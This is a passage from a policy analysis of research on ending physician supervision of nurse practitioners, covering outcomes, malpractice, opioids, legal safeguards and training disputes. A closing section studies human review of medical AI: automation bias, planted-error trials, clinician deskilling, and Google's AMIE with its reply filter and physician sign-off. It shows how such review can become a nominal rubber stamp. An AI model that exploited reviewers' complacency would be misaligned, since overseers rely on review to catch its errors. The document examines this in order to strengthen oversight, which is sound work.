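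McMichael has reported much larger benefits. *Supply-Side Health Policy* (2023) examined deaths between 2005 and 2019 from causes that timely care can often prevent. It reported that relaxing the rules for NPs reduced these deaths by 12 per 100,000 people, and relaxing the rules for PAs reduced them by 10, with larger effects in rural areas. These results are hard to reconcile with Ahn's, or with evidence that the reforms added few NPs. They could still be right if independence mostly moved NPs to places with no other clinician. A more cautious reading is that the states that changed their laws were also improving in other ways.

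Research that looks directly at what NPs do has mostly found little change. Markowitz and Smith cite a study of community health centres by Kurtzman and colleagues (2017), which found that NPs were equally likely to counsel smokers, treat depression and prescribe statins whether or not state law required oversight. Smith's earlier work on primary care found that ending oversight had no effect on unnecessary scans or inappropriate antibiotics. *Recent evidence of nurse practitioner outcomes* cites a 2019 study by Perloff and colleagues that found no link between a state's restrictions and the quality of NPs' primary care. *Scope‐of‐practice laws and the practice patterns of nurse practitioners and physician assistants* (McMichael, 2025) found little evidence that NPs or PAs took up specialty work after states relaxed the rules. Ahn is a partial exception, reporting that NPs prescribed more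 after gaining independence and finding limited evidence that they followed antibiotic guidelines.

### Malpractice payments and discipline

Malpractice records come closer to measuring the harm that supervision is supposed to prevent, and they identify the clinician. Markowitz and Smith used data up to 2019 from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions against clinicians' licences. They compared proportional changes, so if payments on behalf of NPs rose from 10 to 12 in a state that dropped supervision and from 20 to 24 in states that kept it, both rose by a factor of 1.2 and the comparison would show no effect from the law.

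Researchers found no increase in malpractice payments for NPs after independence, or in disciplinary actions against them for unsafe practice or prescribing violations. Malpractice payments for physicians fell by 21% to 24%, partly because an independent NP's patients have no supervising physician to sue. When an NP is supervised, a patient can sue the physician over the NP's mistake even if the physician never met the patient.

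The fall looks too large for that explanation alone. Markowitz and Smith cite an analysis of lawsuits against internal medicine physicians in which failure to monitor subordinates, such as nurses, accounted for 13.5% of paid claims. If that share is typical, removing every such claim would not reduce payments by more than a fifth. Perhaps physicians became more careful once they had fewer charts to sign, or perhaps the states differed in some way the comparison didn't account for. Such a difference would also make the result for NPs less reliable.

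Payments are also a poor measure of how many patients are injured. Many injured patients never sue, and most claims end without a payment. Some payments are missing from the register because clinicians who settle with their own money needn't be reported, and a clinic can sometimes get the plaintiff to drop the clinician from the suit before it settles. Markowitz and Smith reply correctly that these gaps matter only if they change when the supervision law does. But the share of injured patients who sue might change, because lawyers may be less willing to take a small case when they can't also sue a physician and draw on the physician's insurance. Disciplinary records have a similar weakness where independence moves NPs from joint oversight by medical and nursing boards to a nursing board alone, because the two boards may not punish the same conduct.

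### Opioids

Opponents of independence warned that unsupervised NPs would prescribe opioids too freely. In *Occupational Licensing and the Opioid Crisis*, as Markowitz and Smith summarize it, McMichael found that NPs wrote more opioid prescriptions after gaining full practice authority, but physicians wrote fewer, and the total fell. One plausible reason is that some patients moved from physicians to NPs who prescribed more cautiously. In the VA's emergency departments, NPs were 20% less likely than physicians to prescribe an opioid.

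McMichael (2021) used restricted-access death records to estimate that ending the restrictions reduced opioid-related deaths by 5% to 11%. He calculates that 5,000 fewer people would have died in 2018 if every state had allowed independence. About 47,000 people died of opioid overdoses nationwide that year, many of them in states that already allowed independence, so 5,000 is at the very top of what the estimate could support.

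The larger difficulty is that fentanyl reached some states before others. By 2018 illicit fentanyl caused most opioid deaths. It had reached Ohio and Pennsylvania, which kept supervision, years before it was common in Colorado or Nevada, which dropped supervision. A comparison of such states can credit a nursing law for lower death rates that were due to fentanyl's later arrival. It is reasonable to conclude that independence did not produce the surge in opioid prescribing that opponents feared, but it is much less certain that independence saved thousands of lives.

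### Nurse anaesthetists

Some governors exempted their states from Medicare's supervision requirement for nurse anaesthetists. This provided a fairly clean test, because each exemption changed one rule for one profession on a known date. In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) examined about 481,000 Medicare hospital stays for surgery between 1999 and 2005, during which time fourteen states opted out. Deaths and complications did not increase in those states compared with the rest, and Dulisse and Cromwell recommended ending the requirement everywhere.

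The association of nurse anaesthetists paid for the study, but a stronger objection is that billing records don't reliably show which nurses worked alone. Dulisse and Cromwell relied on a billing code for cases that no anaesthesiologist directed. Hospitals may also use that code when an anaesthesiologist was nearby and helped, or when they couldn't document direction to Medicare's standard. The share of operations billed this way also grew in states that had not opted out. Some nurses counted as unsupervised therefore had help, and some hospitals in opt-out states probably changed nothing. The result is reassuring about the opt-outs themselves, but less informative about operations with no anaesthesiologist in the building.

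### Studies that classify the same state differently

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which states had dropped supervision, and when. McMichael and Markowitz examined 22 recent studies and found that they did not all use the same test for this. Six included models based only on NPs' power to prescribe. Four used the power to practise alone, or treated the two powers separately. The rest classified states by whether they had granted full practice authority.

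The choice of definition matters because several states treat independent practice and independent prescribing separately. Before December 1999, an NP in Arizona could practise independently but needed oversight to prescribe, so the state would count as independent in a study of practice laws but not in a study of prescribing laws. Florida's 2020 law covers only NPs in primary care, but McMichael and Markowitz count it as full practice, with a note about the limit. Ahn, who follows their definition, counts Virginia as full practice from 2018 and West Virginia from 2016, although the American Association of Nurse Practitioners leaves both off its list.

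Many researchers also took the dates of law changes from an annual summary written for practising nurses, whose earlier editions gave the date a law passed but not always the date it took effect. Some tried to correct for this by adding a year or more to every date, but the delay varies from one law to another. Some researchers have also combined rules on practice and prescribing with minor rules into a single scale. Kuo and colleagues (2013) had a panel of experts sort states into five categories, which makes it difficult to know which rule caused any difference.

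Suppose dropping supervision causes ten extra hospital admissions for every 10,000 patients. A researcher compares ten states labelled independent with ten labelled supervised, but two states in each group are mislabelled. The independent group then averages eight extra admissions, because two of its states still have supervision, and the supervised group averages two, because two of its states have dropped it. The researcher finds a difference of six instead of ten. With a small sample, the researcher may be unable to distinguish that difference from chance, and so may report no effect.

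Random mistakes of this kind usually make a benefit or a harm look smaller. This is a particular problem for anyone trying to show that ending supervision did no damage, because careless classification makes that result more likely. McMichael and Markowitz's corrected dates should help. But their coding deliberately leaves out whether a state required chart review or on-site visits, so a study that uses it treats a state that required quarterly reviews the same as one that required only a signature.

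### More nurse practitioners and access to primary care

States loosened supervision mainly to make care easier to get. The number of NPs grew from 91,000 in 2007 to 431,000 in 2024, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Harnessing the Capacity of Nurse Practitioners to Increase Access to Primary Care*. But the National Academies' *Ensuring Access to High-Quality Primary Care in the United States* finds that the proportion of people without a usual source of care has not meaningfully improved for more than a decade.

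One reason is that only about a third of NPs work in primary care, according to Chan and Chen. The rest work in specialties, which attract NPs for some of the same reasons they attract physicians. Fewer physicians are also choosing primary care, so many of the new NPs may have replaced doctors instead of adding to them. Access might well have become worse without the new NPs.

Ending supervision also adds clinicians slowly. In *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, Dillender and colleagues used job advertisements to study how employers responded when states relaxed the rules. Employers advertised more NP jobs, NPs' pay rose, and more NPs became self-employed. Employment rose only slightly because a state can't quickly train more NPs, so in the short run employers mostly competed for existing ones. If an NP leaves a specialist's office to open a clinic, the clinic's patients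 may gain, but the specialist's patients may lose that NP's services.

In *Rapid Growth, Uncertain Impact*, an analysis published by the Milbank Memorial Fund in September 2026, O'Reilly-Jacob, Auerbach and colleagues examine whether this growth has improved access to good primary care. They look especially at clinics for people with low incomes or no insurance, which rely heavily on NPs. As their title indicates, they consider the effect uncertain. The increase in check-ups that Traczynski and Udalova found suggests that independence itself helped somewhat, but independence has not ended the shortage that legislators cited when they voted for it.

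Evidence from advocacy groups is often weaker than this. Campaign for Action (2019), which works to carry out the Institute of Medicine's nursing recommendations, summarises research in which women in medically underserved areas were twice as likely to receive a late-stage cancer diagnosis if their state restricted NPs. Underserved women in full-practice states had no such disadvantage. As the group acknowledges, the study compared different states at a single point in time and had cancer records from only 15 of them, so it cannot show that the law was the cause.

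### Three explanations for finding no harm

No study of the rules described here found clear evidence that dropping supervision harmed patients. The small declines in health scores that Ahn found come closest, but they could have other causes. This lack of clear evidence could arise in three ways, so it does not show that the rules were useless.

Supervision may have been unnecessary. If NPs were already treating patients safely without help, a physician who read every chart would have found almost nothing to correct. The primary care trials fit this explanation, as do the findings that NPs treat depression and prescribe statins the same way whether or not the law requires supervision. The VA results count against it for emergency departments, where a good reviewer might in principle have closed the gap between NPs and physicians.

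**Supervision was already nominal.** Many physicians were not reviewing charts, so repeal may have removed only a signature requirement. The finding that NPs' habits hardly changed after repeal fits this explanation as well as the first, because the data would look the same whether supervisors were unwilling to object or had nothing to object to. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often supervisors changed a decision before repeal, or compare the effects of repeal in states that did and did not enforce regular chart review. Data that record only whether a state had full practice authority can't distinguish them.

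**Rare harm would not show up in the data.** If supervision prevented one death a year for every 20,000 patients of NPs, repealing it in a state of six million people, a million of them NP patients, would cause 50 more deaths a year. About 52,000 people die each year in a state of that size, and chance moves the total up or down by a couple of hundred, so nobody could see the 50 deaths in one state's figures. Pooling many states and years reduces the effect of chance, but the result then depends on the states being alike in everything else that affects mortality, which they never are. Chan and Chen needed more than a million visits, and a record of who treated each patient, to find a difference of a quarter of a percentage point in preventable hospitalisations.

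A large harm is unlikely, at least in routine primary care, because the research covered so many outcomes that it would probably have shown up in one of them. But the research cannot reliably distinguish a small harm from none. Where checking has already become a formality, supporters of repeal will have accurate statistics suggesting that removing it was safe.

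## The safeguards that remained

The NPs in the studies of repeal no longer had a legal supervisor, but many other rules still applied to them. Those rules may partly explain why the studies found no clear harm. Arizona and Colorado are useful examples because both are full-practice states where the nursing board alone regulates NPs, according to AANP's summaries of state law.

### Education, certification and the licence

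An NP in either state must first qualify as a registered nurse, then earn a graduate degree and pass a national certification exam. Colorado has required the degree since July 2008 and the certification since July 2010, according to Colorado Revised Statutes' *Requirements for advanced practice registered nurse registration*. Arizona has required national certification of new applicants since July 2004, more than four years after it let NPs prescribe without oversight. Both states exempted nurses who were already practising, so the new requirements fell on people who had not yet entered the profession and were unlikely to lobby against them.

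NPs are certified to treat a particular group of patients. GAPNA's *APRN Regulatory Model* describes six of these "population foci": families and individuals of all ages, adults and older people, newborns, children, women's health, and mental health. A paediatric NP who treats middle-aged men for high blood pressure is working outside the certified group, even if the treatment is correct. But certification does little to restrict how hard a case an NP can take on within that group. An NP with a family certificate can see patients of any age, so the limit excludes few of the people who come to a general clinic.

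Under Arizona Administrative Code's *Board of Nursing* (2021), an NP certificate issued since July 2004 expires when the holder's national certification does, so a private certifying body can end an NP's right to practise. Before they can renew, NPs who have been away from the work for years may need further coursework and 300 to 1,000 hours of practice directly supervised by a physician or another NP in the same field.

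The nursing board's main power is over the licence. Arizona State Legislature's *32-1601. Definitions* lists the penalties, from a fine of up to $1,000 per violation to probation, suspension and revocation. The board can act before a patient is injured, because unprofessional conduct includes anything that "might be harmful" to a patient. Unprofessional conduct also includes a nurse's failure to report evidence that another nurse is incompetent.

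### Prescribing, insurance and referral

An NP with a state licence must also register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe opioids or stimulants, as O*NET OnLine's *License* explains. If the DEA withdraws the registration, the NP can still treat patients but cannot prescribe controlled drugs.

States also run prescription monitoring programmes, databases of the controlled drugs that patients have received. When a pharmacy dispenses an opioid, it records the patient, the drug and the prescriber. A clinician can check whether a patient has been getting the same drug elsewhere, and an investigator can look for unusual prescribing patterns. Arizona NPs who dispense controlled drugs themselves must report them to the programme and keep the prescriptions for at least seven years, according to *Dispensing drugs and devices; RNPs, Ariz. Admin. Code § 4-19-513*. NPs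 who can prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs must take three hours of training on opioids or addiction in each renewal cycle, according to the Arizona State Board of Nursing's *Prescribing Requirements*.

Colorado requires more before an NP can prescribe alone. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Prescriptive authority* requires three years of clinical work, some of which may be as a registered nurse, and then 750 hours with a mentor. An NP who doesn't finish the mentorship within three years loses the provisional right to prescribe. Mentors can be physicians or experienced NPs. They may not demand payment or employment as a condition of taking somebody on, but Colorado's rule is less strict than Georgia's because they may ask to recover reasonable expenses and the cost of their time.

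Under *Professional liability insurance required* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, NPs in independent practice must have insurance of at least $500,000 per claim and $1.5 million a year, unless the board makes an exception by rule. Insurance mainly provides money for injured patients, but it can also keep a dangerous clinician out of practice. Insurers can raise the price for an NP with a record of claims or refuse to sell a policy, and without one the NP can't lawfully work alone. In Maryland, advanced practice nurses without insurance have instead had to tell patients so in writing since October 2024, according to the Maryland Board of Nursing's *Advanced Practice Registered Nurses Regarding Professional Liability Insurance Coverage*.

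Both states also expect NPs to know when to ask for help. Arizona's definition of an NP includes consulting or referring when a case is beyond the nurse's knowledge and experience, though this need not involve a physician. Colorado requires a "safe mechanism" for consulting a physician or referring patients to one. These duties help when an NP recognises that a rash is unfamiliar and sends the patient to a dermatologist, but not when the NP mistakes a dangerous rash for a harmless one.

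### Hospital privileges and the National Practitioner Data Bank

To treat patients in a hospital, an NP needs privileges, the hospital's permission to do particular kinds of work. The hospital checks the NP's training and record and can set its own conditions, including physician oversight. In Arizona the hospital's governing body and its medical staff bylaws determine who may join the medical staff. An NP who owns a clinic and never works in a hospital can avoid this check.

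One record hospitals consult is the National Practitioner Data Bank, which Markowitz and Smith used to study malpractice. Insurers must report the payments they make on a clinician's behalf, and licensing boards must report the sanctions they impose. An NP who loses a licence in one state therefore can't easily hide it when applying for hospital work in another. But patients can't search the register by a clinician's name. Hospitals must also report serious restrictions on a physician's privileges, but reporting them for NPs is voluntary.

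### Medicare and Wisconsin's independent nurses

Payers can still require a physician's involvement after a state stops requiring it. eCFR's *§ 410.75 Nurse practitioners' services*, a federal regulation that dates from 1998, limits Medicare coverage of NPs' services to those performed "while working in collaboration with a physician". This became a practical problem in Wisconsin on 1 September 2026, when experienced NPs could first practise without a collaborating physician.

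In states with a law governing collaboration, the regulation requires the NP to work with a physician under "medical direction and appropriate supervision", following guidelines they developed together or another arrangement that state law provides. In states without one, the NP must document the scope of their practice and their relationships with physicians who can help with problems outside it. The physician doesn't have to be present or examine each patient in either case.

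It isn't clear which of these applies to an independent NP in Wisconsin. The state's new law still defines collaboration and requires it for less experienced NPs, so in one sense Wisconsin has a law on the subject, but the requirement no longer covers independent NPs. Reynolds reports that the law firm Hall Render could not tell which view CMS would take. The firm advised practices to revise their collaborative agreements for now rather than end them.

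Suppose an independent NP opens a clinic in a Wisconsin town that has no doctor. A 40-year-old with a cough who pays cash can be treated without a physician's involvement. A 70-year-old on Medicare can lawfully get the same treatment, but Medicare will pay for it only if the NP has a collaborating physician. If CMS decides that no state law applies, it may be enough for the clinic to keep a note on file about a physician in the next county who takes its difficult cases. If CMS decides otherwise, the NP may have to develop guidelines with that physician and perhaps pay for the physician's time. Few general clinics can do without older patients, so most NPs who own one will need to find a physician anyway.

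Federal law is less strict about some other payments. A state's Medicaid agency may pay an NP directly, whether or not a physician supervises, according to FindLaw's *Nurse practitioner services*. Hall Render's *Wisconsin’s APRN Modernization Act Is Effective September 1* (2026) says that Medicare leaves collaboration to state law for nurse-midwives and nurse anaesthetists. The firm adds that commercial insurers may have conditions like Medicare's, and that many of its own clients still require collaboration for employment or hospital privileges.

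When Wisconsin loosened supervision, it kept its requirement that NPs who can prescribe carry malpractice insurance, according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Advanced Practice Registered Nurse (APRN) Update* (2026). It also added one safeguard, requiring independent NPs to pay into a state fund that covers malpractice awards above the limits of their own policies. According to Hall Render, NPs who keep a collaborating physician probably do not have to pay. The department's *APRN Implementation Frequently Asked Questions* says that these NPs don't have to submit proof of the relationship, though the board may request it if somebody complains.

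### Which safeguards lasted

The table compares these safeguards with four common supervision requirements that an NP with full practice authority no longer has to meet.

| Requirement | Under full practice | Who bears the cost | Recurs with each decision? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree and national certification | Kept | NP | No | Accreditors, certifying bodies, nursing board |
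| State licence | Kept | NP | No | Nursing board |
| Limit to a patient population | Kept | NP, who must turn some patients away | Yes, but the NP applies it alone | Nursing board |
| DEA registration | Kept | NP | No | DEA |
| Prescription monitoring | Kept | State, pharmacies, prescribers | Yes, for controlled drugs | State agencies |
| Liability insurance | Kept in some states | NP or employer | No | Insurer, nursing board |
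| Duty to consult or refer | Kept | NP, patient, patient's insurer | Only when the NP sees a need | Nursing board and courts, afterwards |
| Hospital privileges | Kept | Hospital, NP | No | Hospital |
| Data Bank reports | Kept | Insurers, boards, hospitals | No | Federal government |
| Medicare collaboration | Kept | NP, collaborating physician | No | CMS |
| Chart quotas | Gone | Physician, or an NP who pays a fee | Yes, for a share of charts | Mostly the physician and NP themselves |
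| On-site visits | Gone | Physician, or an NP who pays a fee | No, but they recur on a schedule | Mostly the physician and NP themselves |
| Distance limits | Gone | NPs and patients in remote places | No | State board |
| Limits on NPs per physician | Gone | Physicians and employers | No | State board |

One hypothesis that fits most of the table is that a safeguard tends to last if it applies when somebody enters the profession or after something has gone wrong, doesn't take a second scarce professional's time on each decision, and is enforced by someone other than the clinician or the supervisor. Chart quotas meet none of these conditions. They apply during ordinary work, and they take more physician time as the NP sees more patients. Usually only the NP and the physician know whether the physician read the charts, and both would have more work if the rule were enforced.

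Colorado once required 3,600 hours of supervised prescribing. Physicians felt unable to provide that much supervision, so new graduates could not get jobs and left for neighbouring states, according to CU Anschutz's *CU Faculty, Alumni Impact Practice Requirements in Colorado*. The state kept the requirement but reduced it to a 750-hour mentorship, which takes much less of physicians' time.

Distance limits and limits on the number of NPs per physician fit the hypothesis less well. Neither slows an NP's decisions, and a board could check both with a map and a list of agreements. They probably disappeared because they were pointless without a supervisor. So the hypothesis may explain why supervision as a whole was vulnerable, but it does not explain what happened to every part.

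### Exceptions to the pattern

Pharmacists are the most important exception. A pharmacist reviews each prescription before dispensing it and may refuse to fill it, so every prescription needs a second professional's prior approval. States have kept this check while dropping physician supervision, and in the Done case it worked when supervision had failed. The check may have lasted partly because somebody has to dispense the drug anyway, and the pharmacy earns money by doing so. The pharmacist also works for a different business from the prescriber. Scarce professionals can apparently keep reviewing individual decisions for decades if the review is part of a job that somebody already pays for.

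Wisconsin's limit on invasive pain treatment is another exception. Even an independent NP may need to work with a pain specialist, and there are few such specialists. The medical society had bargained over the law, and these procedures carry more risk than most of an NP's work. But the Legislature defined collaboration loosely enough that the specialist doesn't have to approve each procedure.

Arizona also has an exception for certain clinics in underserved areas, where *Ariz. Admin. Code § 9-24-302* calls for a face-to-face meeting with each NP at least weekly to evaluate their work. The rule applies to a kind of clinic, not to the NP's licence, so repealing supervision in nursing law would not have removed it.

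Colorado, by contrast, dropped a safeguard that met two of the hypothesis's three criteria. In 2019, according to the California Health Care Foundation, NPs there had to write a plan for safe prescribing and update it every year. The plan took no physician's time and did not have to be repeated for each decision, but the state's current prescribing statute does not require one. NPs wrote and updated the plans themselves, and such a requirement can easily become a formality.

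Medicare's rule requires a relationship with a physician and has outlasted many state supervision laws. It is easy to meet when documenting that relationship is enough, and a state legislature can't repeal it. It may have lasted partly because it is so easy to meet, in which case its survival isn't evidence either way about whether it protects patients.

A more general objection to the hypothesis is that Arizona and Colorado both dropped supervision, so supervision is bound to look fragile there. Georgia still requires quarterly chart reviews and yearly site visits, and Texas still requires a physician to delegate prescribing. Costly, poorly enforced rules can evidently last a long time where an organised profession wants to keep them. The hypothesis is better at predicting which safeguards people will try to remove than whether they will succeed.

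### Uneven training

If no physician reviews an NP's work, more depends on the NP's education. In July 2024 Bloomberg published "The Miseducation of America's Nurse Practitioners", an investigation by Caleb Melby, Polly Mosendz and Noah Buhayar. The AMA's *Series details problems with lax nurse-practitioner training standards* quotes the investigation's warning that when NPs "aren't well trained, the results can be tragic." In Bloomberg's *Why You’ll Want to Know How Your Nurse Practitioner Was Trained*, a podcast about the investigation, a man describes how an NP at an urgent care clinic sent his 74-year-old father home with broken ribs, though the son doubted this was safe. A case like that can't show whether the cause was poor training or an ordinary mistake that a well-trained physician might also make.

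KevinMD's *Nurse practitioner reveals startling flaws in APRN education* (2024) supports the criticism with a first-hand account. In it, a graduate of United States University, an accredited for-profit school, describes qualifying as a family NP after a 24-month programme without ever having worked in family practice. The graduate had an approved degree and was eligible for the certification exam, so on paper the entry safeguards had worked.

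More than 75 nursing and health organisations condemned the Bloomberg article, according to AONL's *Nursing groups criticize Bloomberg article on NPs*. In a letter to Bloomberg, AANP (2024) accused the reporters of choosing negative examples and ignoring most of the 50-plus studies it had sent them on the quality of NPs' care. It said that NPs typically have at least six years of formal nursing education, that national bodies accredit their programmes, and that students must demonstrate competence as well as complete their hours. It answered the complaint that some graduates felt unprepared by saying that confidence is different from competence, and cited a survey in which only 42% of paediatric residents who graduated in 2022 felt ready for primary care.

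The letter is right that feeling unready proves little. But those paediatricians had finished a residency of about three years, whereas a new NP in Arizona can practise alone from the start. The 50 studies don't settle the matter either, because average results can be good even if a minority of schools are bad. A more measured reply, Becker's Hospital Review's *We need a more balanced view of NP education*, concedes a "concerning trend" in for-profit programmes but says they do not represent nursing education as a whole. That seems the most defensible position, although it doesn't help a patient who doesn't know where their NP trained.

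Weak schools are a problem for the hypothesis too. An entry requirement can become as nominal as a supervisor's signature if schools earn more by admitting more students and accreditors do not look closely at the clinical training. Some NP students previously had to find their own clinical placements. A federal rule that took effect in July 2024 addresses that part of the problem by requiring schools to provide the placements required for a licence, as AANP pointed out in reply to a later Bloomberg story.

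Nursing boards can act against bad programmes, but slowly. Arizona's board may give a programme up to 18 months to correct its deficiencies, and the programme can ask for a hearing. Most of a class on a 24-month course could graduate in that time. The board also accepts degrees from programmes that other states have approved, so an Arizona patient's safety may depend on how carefully another state's regulators reviewed a programme.

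### When boards find out

Discipline of individual NPs is weak in a different way, because boards mostly investigate after a complaint or a report and do not routinely read charts. Patients often can't tell that a diagnosis was wrong, and some who can tell will change clinicians without complaining. A low rate of discipline could therefore mean that NPs rarely do anything seriously wrong or that the board rarely hears about it. Investigations and hearings also take time, and the NP may keep seeing patients in the meantime unless the board suspends the licence.

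Arizona's duty to report an unfit colleague helps most in a hospital or a large practice, where other nurses see the NP's work every day. An NP who runs a clinic alone may have no colleague who would notice a pattern of mistakes. If that NP also lacks hospital privileges, no credentials committee reviews their record, and the first outsider to see a problem may be a pharmacist, an emergency physician or a malpractice lawyer.

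## How people behave when they must approve an AI's work

Physicians' supervision of nurse practitioners often became nominal though it was still required. Human review of AI systems could become nominal too. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that such review reassures people more than it protects them, partly because clinicians' working conditions leave them little chance to question the output.

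Human review of an AI's work is easier to test than nurse practitioner supervision was, because a researcher can plant an error in the AI's output and count how many reviewers notice it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about language models in medicine, explains that planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews became complacent. The bias can lead people to act on a bad recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

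The same article cites a study from before language models, in which computers misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. A smaller study looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers typically found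 71% of these when working alone and 39% with the AI.

Wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A physician who reads an NP's chart may therefore make much the same error as one who reads an AI's.

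### Rare errors, high volume and time pressure

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in most systems that hospitals would buy. There are good reasons to expect reviewers to do worse with those more accurate systems.

Suppose an AI system drafts prescription renewals and makes a serious mistake in one of every 200. A physician who reviews 100 drafts a day, at two minutes each, will spend more than three hours a day on them and find a mistake about every other day. A colleague who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time and may never learn of the mistakes. If a new version of the system errs only once in 2,000 drafts, the careful physician will find about one mistake in 20 working days, after about 67 hours of reading. Her employer will reasonably ask whether those hours could be better spent, and she will find it hard to stay alert for something she sees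 about once a month.

Time pressure adds to this because a physician can approve a draft by clicking a button, but to reject it she has to work out what is wrong, write a correction and perhaps telephone the patient. *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for a trial described below, also lists fatigue and the diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. A reviewer may assume that the developer has tested the system thoroughly, while the developer assumes that the reviewer will catch whatever the tests missed.

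Some kinds of output are much easier to check than others. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. By contrast, 50 American physicians who worked through difficult written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it again, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but if it is right, review will tend to be weakest for the complicated work that people most want checked.

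### Physicians given partly wrong advice

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations for every patient. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six patients.

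Three physicians scored the answers for the quality of the diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The participating physicians averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases would be about 29 points, twice the average gap. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

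The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among physicians trained to be sceptical. It doesn't show how much of the gap was due to automation bias. No group worked without AI, so some physicians who got a case wrong after bad advice might have got it wrong anyway, and good advice may have corrected similar physicians in the other group. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped a good deal without removing the problem.

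Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some real patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To check whether specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers used a statistical classifier, which could hardly tell the notes on those patients from the notes on others. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ detectably between the two groups either. The specialists may have thought for themselves, or the chatbot may usually have agreed with what they would have concluded anyway. The researchers planted no serious errors, so the trial couldn't show how specialists would have responded to one.

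### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer also has to remain able to do the work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Four centres in Poland introduced it at the end of 2021, and from then on it was switched on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after.

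The same 19 doctors performed all 1,443 examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using the software, and in 22.4% afterwards, on days when it was off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

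But something else may have changed over those months. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, stayed the same.

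If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a prompt and looked less carefully when none could appear. This may describe the fall better than "loss of skill", because three months is a short time to forget what one has learned over 28 years. Better habits might then restore their performance quickly, but until that happened their patients would be no better off than if the doctors had lost skill.

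A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, reports that they followed more than 4,700 matched cases at one centre for three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without the software, while weaker ones stayed about the same. This study was also observational, and its team included developers of the software. The evidence is too limited and mixed to say yet that AI generally erodes clinicians' skills. Patients may also gain overall where the software is always on, since in one trial of 685 patients it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a doctor who has come to depend on the software is less able to notice when it misses something.

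### Google's study of AMIE

The closest experimental parallel to NP supervision comes from Google. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) modeled the supervision of a medical AI, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on that of NPs and PAs. They then put the AI, NPs and PAs, and physicians under the same review.

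AMIE interviewed each patient by text chat. It was not allowed to offer a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a separate AI component screened every reply and rewrote any that contained either. After the interview, AMIE wrote up the case with its likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician later read all of this along with the transcript. The physician could edit the notes and the message, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Google calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present for the interview. It is still prior approval, since patients get no diagnosis or advice until the physician agrees to it.

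One comparison group had ten NPs and ten PAs, and the other had 20 primary care physicians with at most five years' experience when Google recruited them. Both groups did AMIE's job under AMIE's restrictions. Actors played patients in 60 cases, going through each case once with AMIE and once with each human group. British guidance expects PAs to handle half of the conditions on their own, but not the other half.

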